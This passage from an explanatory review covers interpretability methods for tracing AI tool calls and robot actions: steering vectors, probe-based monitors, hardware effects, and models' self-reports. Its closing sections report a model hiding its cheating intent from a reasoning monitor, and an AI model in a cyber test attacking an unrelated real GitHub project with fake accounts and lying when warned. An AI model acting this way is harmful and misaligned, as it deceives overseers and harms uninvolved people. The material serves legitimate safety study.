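Wu and colleagues tested this with a second vector, built from the output weights of the tools' names, that only raised the name's score. They compared the two vectors at every layer. Near the last layer, the second vector did at least as well as the original. In the middle layers, the original switched more pairs in all three models they examined. They then removed the parts of the original vector that lay along the output directions of all 15 tools. In the middle layers where its advantage had been largest, 92 to 100% of the switches remained, but in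 the last layer at most two of the 210 pairs still switched.

This shows that changes in the middle layers can affect the choice through later computation. To test whether natural differences work the same way, the researchers took the difference in internal state between two real requests and copied it into one of the runs. The part of that difference along the steering vector accounted for 30 to 84% of its total effect. The vector therefore captures something that varies between ordinary requests, but other parts of the state also matter.

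The vector affected the tool's inputs, such as the query "weather in Tokyo", only by changing the text that came before them. Writing the new tool's name into the text without steering produced similar inputs. The model continued from whatever name was there, and the results were sometimes absurd. For example, a request to translate "hello" into French became a request to play a song called "hello". Attempts to control an input's value directly failed.

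### Monitoring decisions and repairing them

A monitor could use a model's internal states to detect a decision to call a tool before the call is sent. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse features to predict whether the next step of a task needs a tool. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the full states were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer sparse features because an auditor can inspect them.

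A second probe classified the upcoming action as low, medium or high risk, with 90.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS. Low-risk actions made up 89% of the test cases, so a monitor that labelled every action low risk would have been almost as accurate. The probe correctly identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions but classified 17 of the other 20 as low risk.

To check which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater removed the ten most important ones and ran the probe again, which changed its answer in four of ten cases. Because they did not remove the features from the model itself and let it continue, the test shows what the probe depends on but not what controls the tool call. They leave that question to future work.

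The results contain some evidence that the two differ. When GPT-OSS replayed tasks from the test data, it failed to call a tool in 343 steps that needed one, and the probe had indicated the need in about 258 of them. The probe is therefore useful for catching omissions, but the signal it detects cannot be enough to produce a call, because it was present in steps where the model made none.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with a monitor that treats a tool call as suspect when the model's state is about equally close to the average states for two tools. Given a random wrong call and a random correct one, the monitor ranks the wrong one as riskier 61 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. But when the researchers replaced the model's choice with the tool whose average was closest, the success rate on 20 airline tasks changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models.

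Li and Li (2026) go further in *When Does Correction Become Repair?* and ask whether intervening on such decisions improves them. In their main tests, a model can call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. A probe checks for a particular kind of mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should decline, and the system adds a matching vector only if the probe detects that mistake.

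For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, this gave a net gain of 55 correct decisions. The full results for the requests on which the system intervened are less encouraging:

| Decision before | Decision after | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 46 |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 47 |
| Correct | Correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The intervention turned more than half of the correct decisions it affected into errors. Li and Li illustrate why with an example in which the model's action changes from searching for flights to asking the user for information. The change corrects an error if the user has not said where the flight should leave from. If the user has asked for something the tools cannot do, the model should have declined, so the change replaces one error with another. If the request was already complete, the search was correct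 and the question is unnecessary.

They therefore count an intervention as a repair only if it passes tests fixed in advance. Of the decisions it changes away from the wrong action, most must change to the right one, with enough data to rule out chance. It must also do little damage to decisions that were already correct, and the vector must do better than random vectors of the same strength. In each of the three models that went through this procedure, none of 59 random vectors matched it.

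Only Qwen3-8B passed every test. The intervention moved 52 of its decisions away from the wrong action, and 38 of those changed to the right one. It spoiled none of the six correct decisions it was applied to, but six is too few to show that it is safe for correct decisions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 9B showed effects in the same direction, but their results were too uncertain to pass.

Results from an earlier set of models show why the comparison with random vectors was useful. In Mistral 7B, the intended vector improved a net 12 decisions, but its exact opposite improved 19 and random vectors improved 29 on average. Almost any disturbance seems to have helped that model, so the 12 improvements are not good evidence that the vector worked as intended.

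Even a genuine repair in this sense may not correct whatever went wrong inside the model. In Qwen3-8B, directly shifting the output scores produced 37 correct decisions, almost the same as the 38 from steering. Shifting the scores also changed more errors into other wrong actions, 21 compared with 14, but that difference could be due to chance. The tests cover only the type of action, so a repaired decision to call a tool could still lead to a call with the wrong inputs.

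### From the text of a call to its effect

These tool experiments mostly measured text. Gong and colleagues looked at the first token, Wu and colleagues at the written call, and Li and Li at the scores for types of action. The effect of a call then depends on the harness and the tool.

Suppose a model with the file-writing tool from the verb experiments writes a call to save a report. The prompt in those experiments specifies that the tool's name and inputs go in a structured record between two special markers, which the harness's parser looks for. Mistral and Granite models open their calls with different markers, so a parser written only for Qwen would probably treat their calls as ordinary text and no file would be saved, even though the decision inside the model was the same.

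The harness may then check the call before running it. Tatsat and Shater describe a system that can allow an action, run it in an isolated environment, send it to a person for review or block it. Wu and colleagues also think independent checks of permissions and input formats still have a role. If the call passes, the tool's own code determines what it does, for example whether saving the report overwrites an older file with the same name.

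| Part of the effect | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Tool named, file name and contents | The model's states and weights, and the rule for picking tokens |
| Whether the text counts as a call | The parser |
| Whether the call runs | Permission rules, or a person who reviews it |
| What happens to an existing file | The tool's code |

The division is less clear than the table suggests, because the harness also affects the model before the model writes anything. The harness usually supplies the tool descriptions and the format template, and removing the template almost eliminated tool calls in Qwen3-8B. Even if an engineer traces an unwanted call to the state at layer 24, the best fix may be to change the prompt.

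An investigator can separate these contributions with two experiments, one that changes the model's state while keeping the harness fixed and one that changes the harness while keeping the text of the call fixed. For example, an agent might email a customer list to the wrong address. If changing a state changes the address, that state helps explain why the list went to that person. If a permission rule would have blocked the email, its absence helps explain why the list went out at all. Both can count as causes on Halpern and Pearl's definition, but only the state explains the choice of address. Correcting the state or adding the rule could have prevented the leak.

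### Steering models that control robots

With robots, researchers can measure movements as well as text. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "place penguin in basket" and computes the robot's next movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes each layer as holding one vector for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the upcoming action. Other software turns the model's output into commands for the robot's joints. The resulting movement changes the next image, so a small change in one internal state can affect everything that follows.

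Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer such models through their internal states. Developers usually build them from models that already handle images and language, so many feed-forward units still favour particular words. The researchers found units that favour words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

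The simulation experiments used OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights, on ten household tasks. With the "fast" units active, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average than with the "slow" units active. This figure compares two interventions, so it does not show how much either changed the robot's normal movement. "Up" units from the later half of the model had almost as much effect as "up" units chosen from all layers, while those from the earlier half had very little.

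The researchers also tested a smaller model, π0-FAST, on a real UR5 robot arm. They first trained it on examples in which the arm carried a toy penguin at different heights or a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions didn't mention height or speed. For each test, the researchers chose six units based on the words those units favoured.

Steering with the "low" units produced the lowest paths over ten attempts, while the "high" units and six random units had little effect. In the speed test, the "slow" units reduced the predicted movement at each step and the "fast" units did little. The arm carried out only the unsteered commands in this test, while the model computed the steered commands for comparison. Every version therefore received the same images, but the test measured only how steering changed the commands, not how it changed the arm's actual speed.

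Steering can also make a robot fail at its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) held OpenVLA's motion-related units at a high fixed value in four groups of simulated tasks. When they tried to raise the arm, the success rate fell from 71.4% to 27.4%, and the average height of the robot's hand fell in all four groups. When they tried to speed up the arm, the success rate fell to 1.9%.

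They proposed adjusting the steering strength at every step. One version uses a standard feedback rule, and the other uses a small controller that they trained with rewards for both the desired movement and task success. The table gives their results for speed in centimetres per second. The last row comes from a separate set of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | Speed: unsteered | Speed: fixed | Speed: trained controller | Success: unsteered | Success: fixed | Success: trained controller |
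|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 11.3 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 58% | 1.5% | 66.5% |
| Goal | 14.0 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 77.5% | 2.5% | 83% |
| Object | 14.2 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 72% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Spatial | 17.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 78% | 1% | 78.5% |
| BridgeData | 16.9 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 40% | 14.9% | 48.9% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback allows effective steering without reducing success. But in the first four rows, the trained controller hardly changed either the average speed or a measure that leaves out slow phases such as grasping. The robot may have kept succeeding mainly because the steering was weak. The last row is better evidence, because speed rose by about a quarter and the robot succeeded more often. Since they trained the controller partly for success, some of that improvement may have nothing to do with what the units mean.

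It is also odd to look for speed in a single state. As Babu and colleagues point out, OpenVLA computes each action from the current image alone, so no single run of the model contains information about how fast the arm has been moving. A state can make the next step longer, but the speed of the whole movement depends on a series of states and on the robot's response to each command.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced whole states instead of pushing them in one direction. They recorded a model's states during one task, then copied them step by step into a run with a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, a newer model related to π0-FAST, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, which have different designs.

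On a real UR10e arm, the copied states made the robot carry out the recorded task in all 26 attempts in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. The robot never did so without the copied states or with random directions. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts the arm released at the recorded position, after picking up another block that happened to be there or closing on empty air.

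Grant and colleagues infer that the states encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than an understanding of the task. The experiment shows that the copied states are enough to direct the arm to a place. But in the main simulated tests, the researchers overwrote states late in the part of the model that generates movements, at every step and for every part of the action. The new image had little chance to affect the output after that, so the robot might have replayed the old path even if the model normally adjusts to where objects are.

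Ordinary runs, in which no states were copied, are better evidence for their view. When they moved a basket five centimetres to the left in such a run, the robot dropped a can of soup on the floor. They also varied the instruction separately from the scene. With an empty instruction, a version of OpenVLA still succeeded at 96% of tasks in which the scene made the goal fairly clear, compared with 99.2% normally. On tasks where the instruction was needed to determine the goal, success fell from 98.8% to 12%. A correct movement on the first kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the instruction caused it.

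## Studies of the hardware that runs the computation

The researchers who copied states between prompts, or into a robot's controller, named a layer and a position in the text, and the software found the numbers. They did not need to know where on a chip those states were. Studies of the machines themselves give a better idea of when a state's physical location is useful to know.

### How a served model occupies its chips

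Engineers usually split each layer of a large model across several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chips sharing a layer in large training runs are usually in the same machine, because connections within a machine are fast.

A request may also move between machines partway through. *Import AI 427* (Clark, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company ByteDance that reads prompts on one type of hardware and writes responses on another. Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while the speed of writing depends more on memory.

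On a single chip, the same circuits process different layers and different users' requests in rapid succession. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, points out that memory has no physical boundaries between pieces of data and that programs can move data around in it. Shiller calls a system "enbrained" to the extent that particular pieces of hardware always carry out the same major parts of its algorithm and are used by no other system. A chip built only for Bitcoin mining is highly enbrained and human brains are fairly enbrained, but today's AI servers are not.

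A small example shows what an address leaves out. Suppose that at layer 20 the Tokyo request has the state (1, 2), the Oslo request has the state (2, −1), and the layer multiplies both by the same matrix:

$$(1,\ 2)\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix} = (5,\ 8), \qquad (2,\ -1)\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix} = (5,\ -4)$$

Chip A holds the first column of the matrix and computes the first number of each result, and chip B does the same for the second column and second number. Chip A writes its results to addresses 7 and 8. The Tokyo request then finishes, and a request about Lima replaces it in the batch.

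| Moment | Chip A, address 7 | Chip A, address 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 5 (Tokyo) | 5 (Oslo) |
| Layer 21 | 2 (Tokyo) | 9 (Oslo) |
| Layer 20, next batch | 5 (Oslo) | 1 (Lima) |

Address 7 holds a 5 twice, first for Tokyo and later for Oslo, so an investigator needs the time as well as the address. The investigator also needs the program's record of which address belongs to which request to tell the two 5s apart. If the program had put Oslo first in the first batch, the two addresses would have held the same voltages at layer 20. Each 5 is only half of the state, and chip B holds the other half.

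### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Researchers have used an older and much simpler chip to test how much they can learn by damaging physical parts. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal.

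"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated brain damage in a simulated microprocessor by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on permanently. The study counted a video game as disabled if the system failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

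Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that one of the 186 transistors is a Donkey Kong transistor because its loss stops only that game. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as one that adds two binary digits, which any program can use. A game may depend on a particular transistor only because it needs a certain instruction before its first frame, and a fourth game might need it too. The test is also weak evidence about the 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect, since some could matter during play.

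The causal claim is true, because with that transistor stuck on, Donkey Kong does not start and the other two games do. But this result does not show what the transistor's function is. A similar limit applies to single weights whose removal ruins a language model's text.

Other methods also gave misleading results. The switching rates of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew that those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Similarly, a probe can read information that a model doesn't use. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether past activity in one area helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the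 results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

A circuit's location on this chip is partly related to its function, since engineers can point to the area of silicon that adds numbers and to the areas that store them. But all three games use the same areas, and the instructions in memory determine which game appears on the screen. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip perfectly from its complete wiring diagram, but the methods they were testing did not let them explain how it works.

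### Replies to the microprocessor study

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already made a similar point with a story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that a working display requires the video card, but she still does not know how the computer works.

One response is that the experimenters chose the wrong behaviours. *Neuroscience needs behavior* cites the microprocessor study but questions whether examining the processor is the best way to find the processes behind behaviour. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have controlled exactly which code was running, for instance by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. A whole video game involves too many operations at once.

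Damaging one part at a time can also miss parts that can replace each other. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) damaged each unit and connection separately in a small network that played an arcade game, and compared this with damaging several elements together. They reasoned that functions often depend on groups of interacting parts. The microprocessor study could not have detected two transistors that replace each other, just as removing single attention heads can miss a backup head.

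*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the lesson to AI models and argues that the problem gets worse with size, since GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the microprocessor only 3,510 transistors. The comparison is loose, because a weight is a number in memory, whereas a transistor is a physical part that many programs share. Researchers who study language models can also use prompts that differ in one verb, which is close to the control that Jonas and Kording wanted. They have begun to test their methods on networks with known circuits, as Jonas and Kording recommended. The warning is still a good one, because even if removing an attention head disrupts a model's handling of weather requests, that alone doesn't show that the head is specific to weather.

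### How other people's requests can change an answer

Physical circumstances can alter a model's output even when every part works correctly. The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, although setting the server to always pick the most probable token should make the text identical each time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) identifies the main reason a language model can give different results for the same input as the number of requests that a server handles together, which rises and falls with demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers used to attribute the variation to the way chips run many operations in parallel. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and parallel operations may finish in an unpredictable order. The paper showed that this explanation was incomplete, because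 repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics chip gives the same result down to the last bit. The number of requests handled together also affects results on servers that use other kinds of chip.

Changing the batch size can change how the software groups its additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits, and the score for a weather tool is the sum of 100 and four contributions of 0.4. If the chip starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, then adds 100 and rounds 101.6 to 102. If a search tool scored 101, the system would choose the search tool in the first case and the weather tool in the second.

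Real chips keep more digits than this, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But the model continues from whichever token the server picks, so the rest of the text can also differ.

Thinking Machines tested the explanation by writing versions of the operations that do not depend on the batch size. Qwen3-8B then gave repeatable outputs. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the fix changed how the server carried out the arithmetic without changing the model.

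An investigator who wants to reconstruct a tool call may need to know the batch size as well as the prompt, the weights and the random draws, unless the server uses operations whose results don't depend on batch size. In a close case, the model might have called another tool if fewer people had been using the service. The other users' requests would then have affected the call without passing any information to it, and they would not help explain why the model was considering a weather tool at all.

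### Faulty chips

Some chips give wrong results without an error message, a fault called silent data corruption. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that it caused six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because of such faults. They paired each with a healthy machine that ran the same training at the same time. All the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

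They wanted to know where errors began, which is difficult when one error leads to others. After each attention or feed-forward block, they compared the two machines' results and then overwrote the faulty machine's numbers with the healthy machine's, so the next block always started from correct inputs. This is much like activation patching, except that the copied state comes from another machine processing the same text.

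Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values that attention produced in the forward pass were wrong. On another, about six in 100 billion were wrong, and three machines made no errors in this test. Errors tended to come in bursts, and on some machines the wrong values were at times off by an average of more than 100 times the correct ones. In a different test with a deeper model, the three machines that had made no errors all made small ones, although those on one machine were negligible. A chip that computes correctly on one workload can therefore still make errors on another.

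In the second test, the researchers measured how far the faults disturbed the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The largest error was 5.1% of the gradient's size. Over longer training, models on faulty machines predicted text about as well as models on healthy ones, but their weights drifted to different values. During further training of existing models, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, and in some cases the fault ruined the weights.

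A small error can do more damage than a large one. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some faults fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, so it matters where in the computation a fault enters. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes looking for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This worked well in models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

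A hardware defect is in a particular machine and can't be found by examining the program, because the same program runs correctly on the machine next to it. If the defect corrupts a model's weights during training, developers copy the damage to every server that will run the model, and the weights don't show which machine caused it. If a training fault made a model call a tool too often, replacing the chip that serves the model would not help, though it probably would if the fault were in that chip.

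### Networks trained to have a map

In an ordinary network, a unit's index is unrelated to its function. Some researchers have changed this by assigning units to positions on a grid and training the network so that neighbouring units have similar functions.

*TopoLM* (2024) describes a language model trained with a constraint that favours smooth changes in activity across its grid of units. The model developed separate clusters of units that responded to nouns and to verbs. As in the brain, this separation appeared for concrete words but not for abstract ones. *Topoformer* (2025) instead restricts connections inside the attention layers to nearby units. In a version of BERT trained this way, every layer developed some spatial organisation. *TopoLM* reports finding no contrast between nouns and verbs in that model, so the kind of spatial organisation that develops seems to depend on how the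 training encourages it.

The main benefit so far has been to neuroscience. *TopoNets* (2025) reports networks for images and for language. In every visual brain region tested, the image networks predicted activity better than an earlier model with a map did. A map could also help interpretability researchers find candidates for an experiment, since they could start with a region instead of thousands of scattered units.

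A map seems to reduce performance only modestly. Topoformer reports that its constraints did not significantly compromise performance, though BERT is a small model by current standards. TopoLM says that better benchmark scores were not its aim. These results don't show how much a map would reduce performance in a model the size of those that companies now sell.

These maps also need not correspond to places on a chip, since two neighbours on the grid can be far apart in memory. As in an ordinary network, shuffling the units together with their weights would leave the outputs the same, although it would destroy the map. A unit's position on the map is evidence of what it does, because training linked the two, but its influence still comes from its connections. A cluster that responds to verbs might not affect verbs in the output at all, and testing whether it does requires intervening on it.

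In hardware with dedicated circuits, the physical location of a computation could also help identify what it does. Shiller thinks such hardware may suit robots that have to react quickly on their own, but that there are good reasons to keep using general-purpose chips in large shared servers. An engineer might be able to point to the grasping circuit in such a robot, which nobody can do for the weather tool on a server.

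### The chip, the running process or the conversation

If a state has no lasting place in the hardware, what is it a state of? Philosophers have discussed this mainly to work out which thing, if any, would have a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe four candidates that Chalmers distinguished in 2025.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function defined by the design and the weights | It does not change during a conversation |
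| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model for a time | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on any hardware | A service may switch models halfway through |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | Internal states do not carry over from one model to the next |

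*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, chooses the thread as the thing we talk to. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. In passages quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Birch notes that one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, and argues that nobody is present throughout the conversation. The transcript links the replies only as medical notes link a patient's appointments with different doctors.

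The same essay answers with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines. The cart keeps its contents and customers can add to it, so there is little reason to call it unreal. The essay adds that doctors differ in many ways besides the notes they have read, while two copies of a model with the same weights and the same text do not. This is a good answer to the claim that the conversation has no continuity. Whether that continuity is enough for a person or a mind to persist depends on a theory of personal identity, which the shopping cart example doesn't provide.

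Beckmann and Butlin argue that Birch overlooks the stored keys and values that attention uses. To predict the token at position 101, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, one for each combination of 8 heads, 80 layers and 100 positions. Each link carries 128 numbers. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude began the new line, and attention then made it available to later steps.

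When a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds this store by running the transcript through the model again. With the same weights, the new states are almost identical to the old ones. A different model cannot use the old store, and might settle on "habit" instead of "rabbit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. They also take seriously the idea that minds belong to personas, the stable characters that a model adopts.

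Others doubt that the question has one answer. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, considers chips that interleave the computations for many chats. He finds it coherent to say that many minds could be present, or that at most one could. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, counts agents by their coherent sets of beliefs and desires, so the number does not depend on a machine's boundaries. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for a physical answer reaches a dead end.

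An investigator who leaves the question of minds open still has to know how the system moved a conversation between servers. Suppose the first server has the "rabbit" state in its store and has written "His hunger", and someone erases that state just before the conversation moves to a second server. If the system copies the store across, the rhyme may change. If the second server rebuilds the store from the transcript, the erasure has no effect, because the second server works out its own rhyme from the words.

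In the second case, two nearly identical "rabbit" states occur in what may be the same virtual instance, but only the one on the second server leads directly to the word. The first could have contributed only through the words "His hunger". An investigator can tell the states apart by location, though not by content or conversation, and only if they already know which server wrote the word and what passed between the two machines. The path from state to output is therefore the better guide. To trace it, an investigator would need a log of when the conversation moved and whether the system copied the store or rebuilt it.

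## Models' own reports and investigations of incidents

An investigator who cannot access a model's internal states can still ask the model why it acted, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Models nearly always give an answer, but that answer is another output with its own internal causes, and it may not identify the state that caused the action.

### A wrong account of an addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel routes. One worked with rough sizes and led to features for a sum of about 92. The other used only the last digits, and features for "6 plus 9" led to features for a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

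When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method needs a state that records the carry, like the one researchers looked for in Llama 3.1 8B, but the graph contained no carrying step.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned how to add during training. An attribution graph is incomplete, so there could be a carrying state that it doesn't show. But the only evidence for the schoolbook account is the model's own report, and a model that had read many arithmetic lessons would probably give the same report however it did the sum.

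### Noticing an added vector

A model's reports could be wrong about arithmetic and still depend on its internal states in other cases. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. He made a vector for a word by recording the model's state when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracting the average state for other words. He told the model that researchers might plant a thought in it, added the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

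Claude Opus 4.1 detected the vector and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, it never reported a planted thought. It did not detect weak vectors, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent. Lindsey also checked that the vectors did not make the model say "yes" to everything, by adding them while it answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

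The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3%, and its report of a planted thought is good evidence that there was one. Its denial is very weak evidence that there was none, because it missed about four in five vectors.

In another experiment, closer to an investigation of an action, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the model's internal states before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

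The model's answer therefore depended on an internal state, which the addition case did not show. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word himself and no state of the model had produced it. So a report can depend on the model's internal states and still be wrong about the cause.

Later work has repeated the detection result and narrowed what it means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) also found detection without false alarms in open models, and traced the ability to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Because an added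 vector is an unusual disturbance, detecting one is weak evidence that a model can identify the ordinary state behind a tool call.

### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the action. If editing the text changes the action, that shows the text affects the action, but the text may still leave out other things that affected it.

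An experiment at OpenAI shows how training can widen this gap. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks it could cheat on, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its reasoning often found explicit plans to cheat. When the researchers strongly penalized such reasoning, the model learned to leave its intent out of the text but still often cheated. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked.

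Investigators who use a model's written reasoning to find the cause of an incident need to know whether training ever penalised what the model wrote, because reasoning that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence if it did. Reasoning can also omit influences without any such penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, so a motive's absence from the text is weak evidence that it played no part.

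### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well several models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

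XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of these runs. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network obtained software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 said it was an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved it, and the run ended when the model reached its token limit.

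Mythos 5 had written that the people it was dealing with were simulated "personas", which suggests that it attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI was not ready to accept this explanation in August. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

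The set-up may also have contributed. Some challenges had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended route, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. An impossible task gives a model a reason to look for another route, but it does not explain why a model would deceive a stranger.

### Replaying the attack with the details changed

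If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary the model has written. The researchers took the summary from that point and corrected the words that wrongly described people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Another program invented the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

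Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 statements in place. In another version, the researchers interrupted the task and asked about the maintainer. Once they had added about four statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

This counts heavily against the simple explanation. But it does not show that Mythos 5 judged the attack harmful while carrying it out, because the model may have made that judgement only when asked. Between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained written reasoning about real-world harm. The information was in the summary and the model could use it to answer a question, but this does not show that the model used it when choosing its next action.

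An explicit order had more effect. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in three of 25 replays. That is still worrying, but the drop from 25 shows the outcome was not fixed when the replays began.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it carry on. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file called CLAUDE.md in the project as a sign of a simulation. But a real project is just as likely to contain that file if a human developer uses Claude to help write code. In other answers, Mythos 5 argued circularly that the maintainer must be staged because the exercise needed a way in. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured a simulation, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of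 ability is not a good explanation for these errors.

The pattern is real, but it is less certain that the biased arguments reflect a motive. The maintainer was real, and graders may be slower to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. The researchers also took most of these arguments from answers to their questions, not from the reasoning that preceded the attack, though they found similar errors in a preliminary look at that reasoning.

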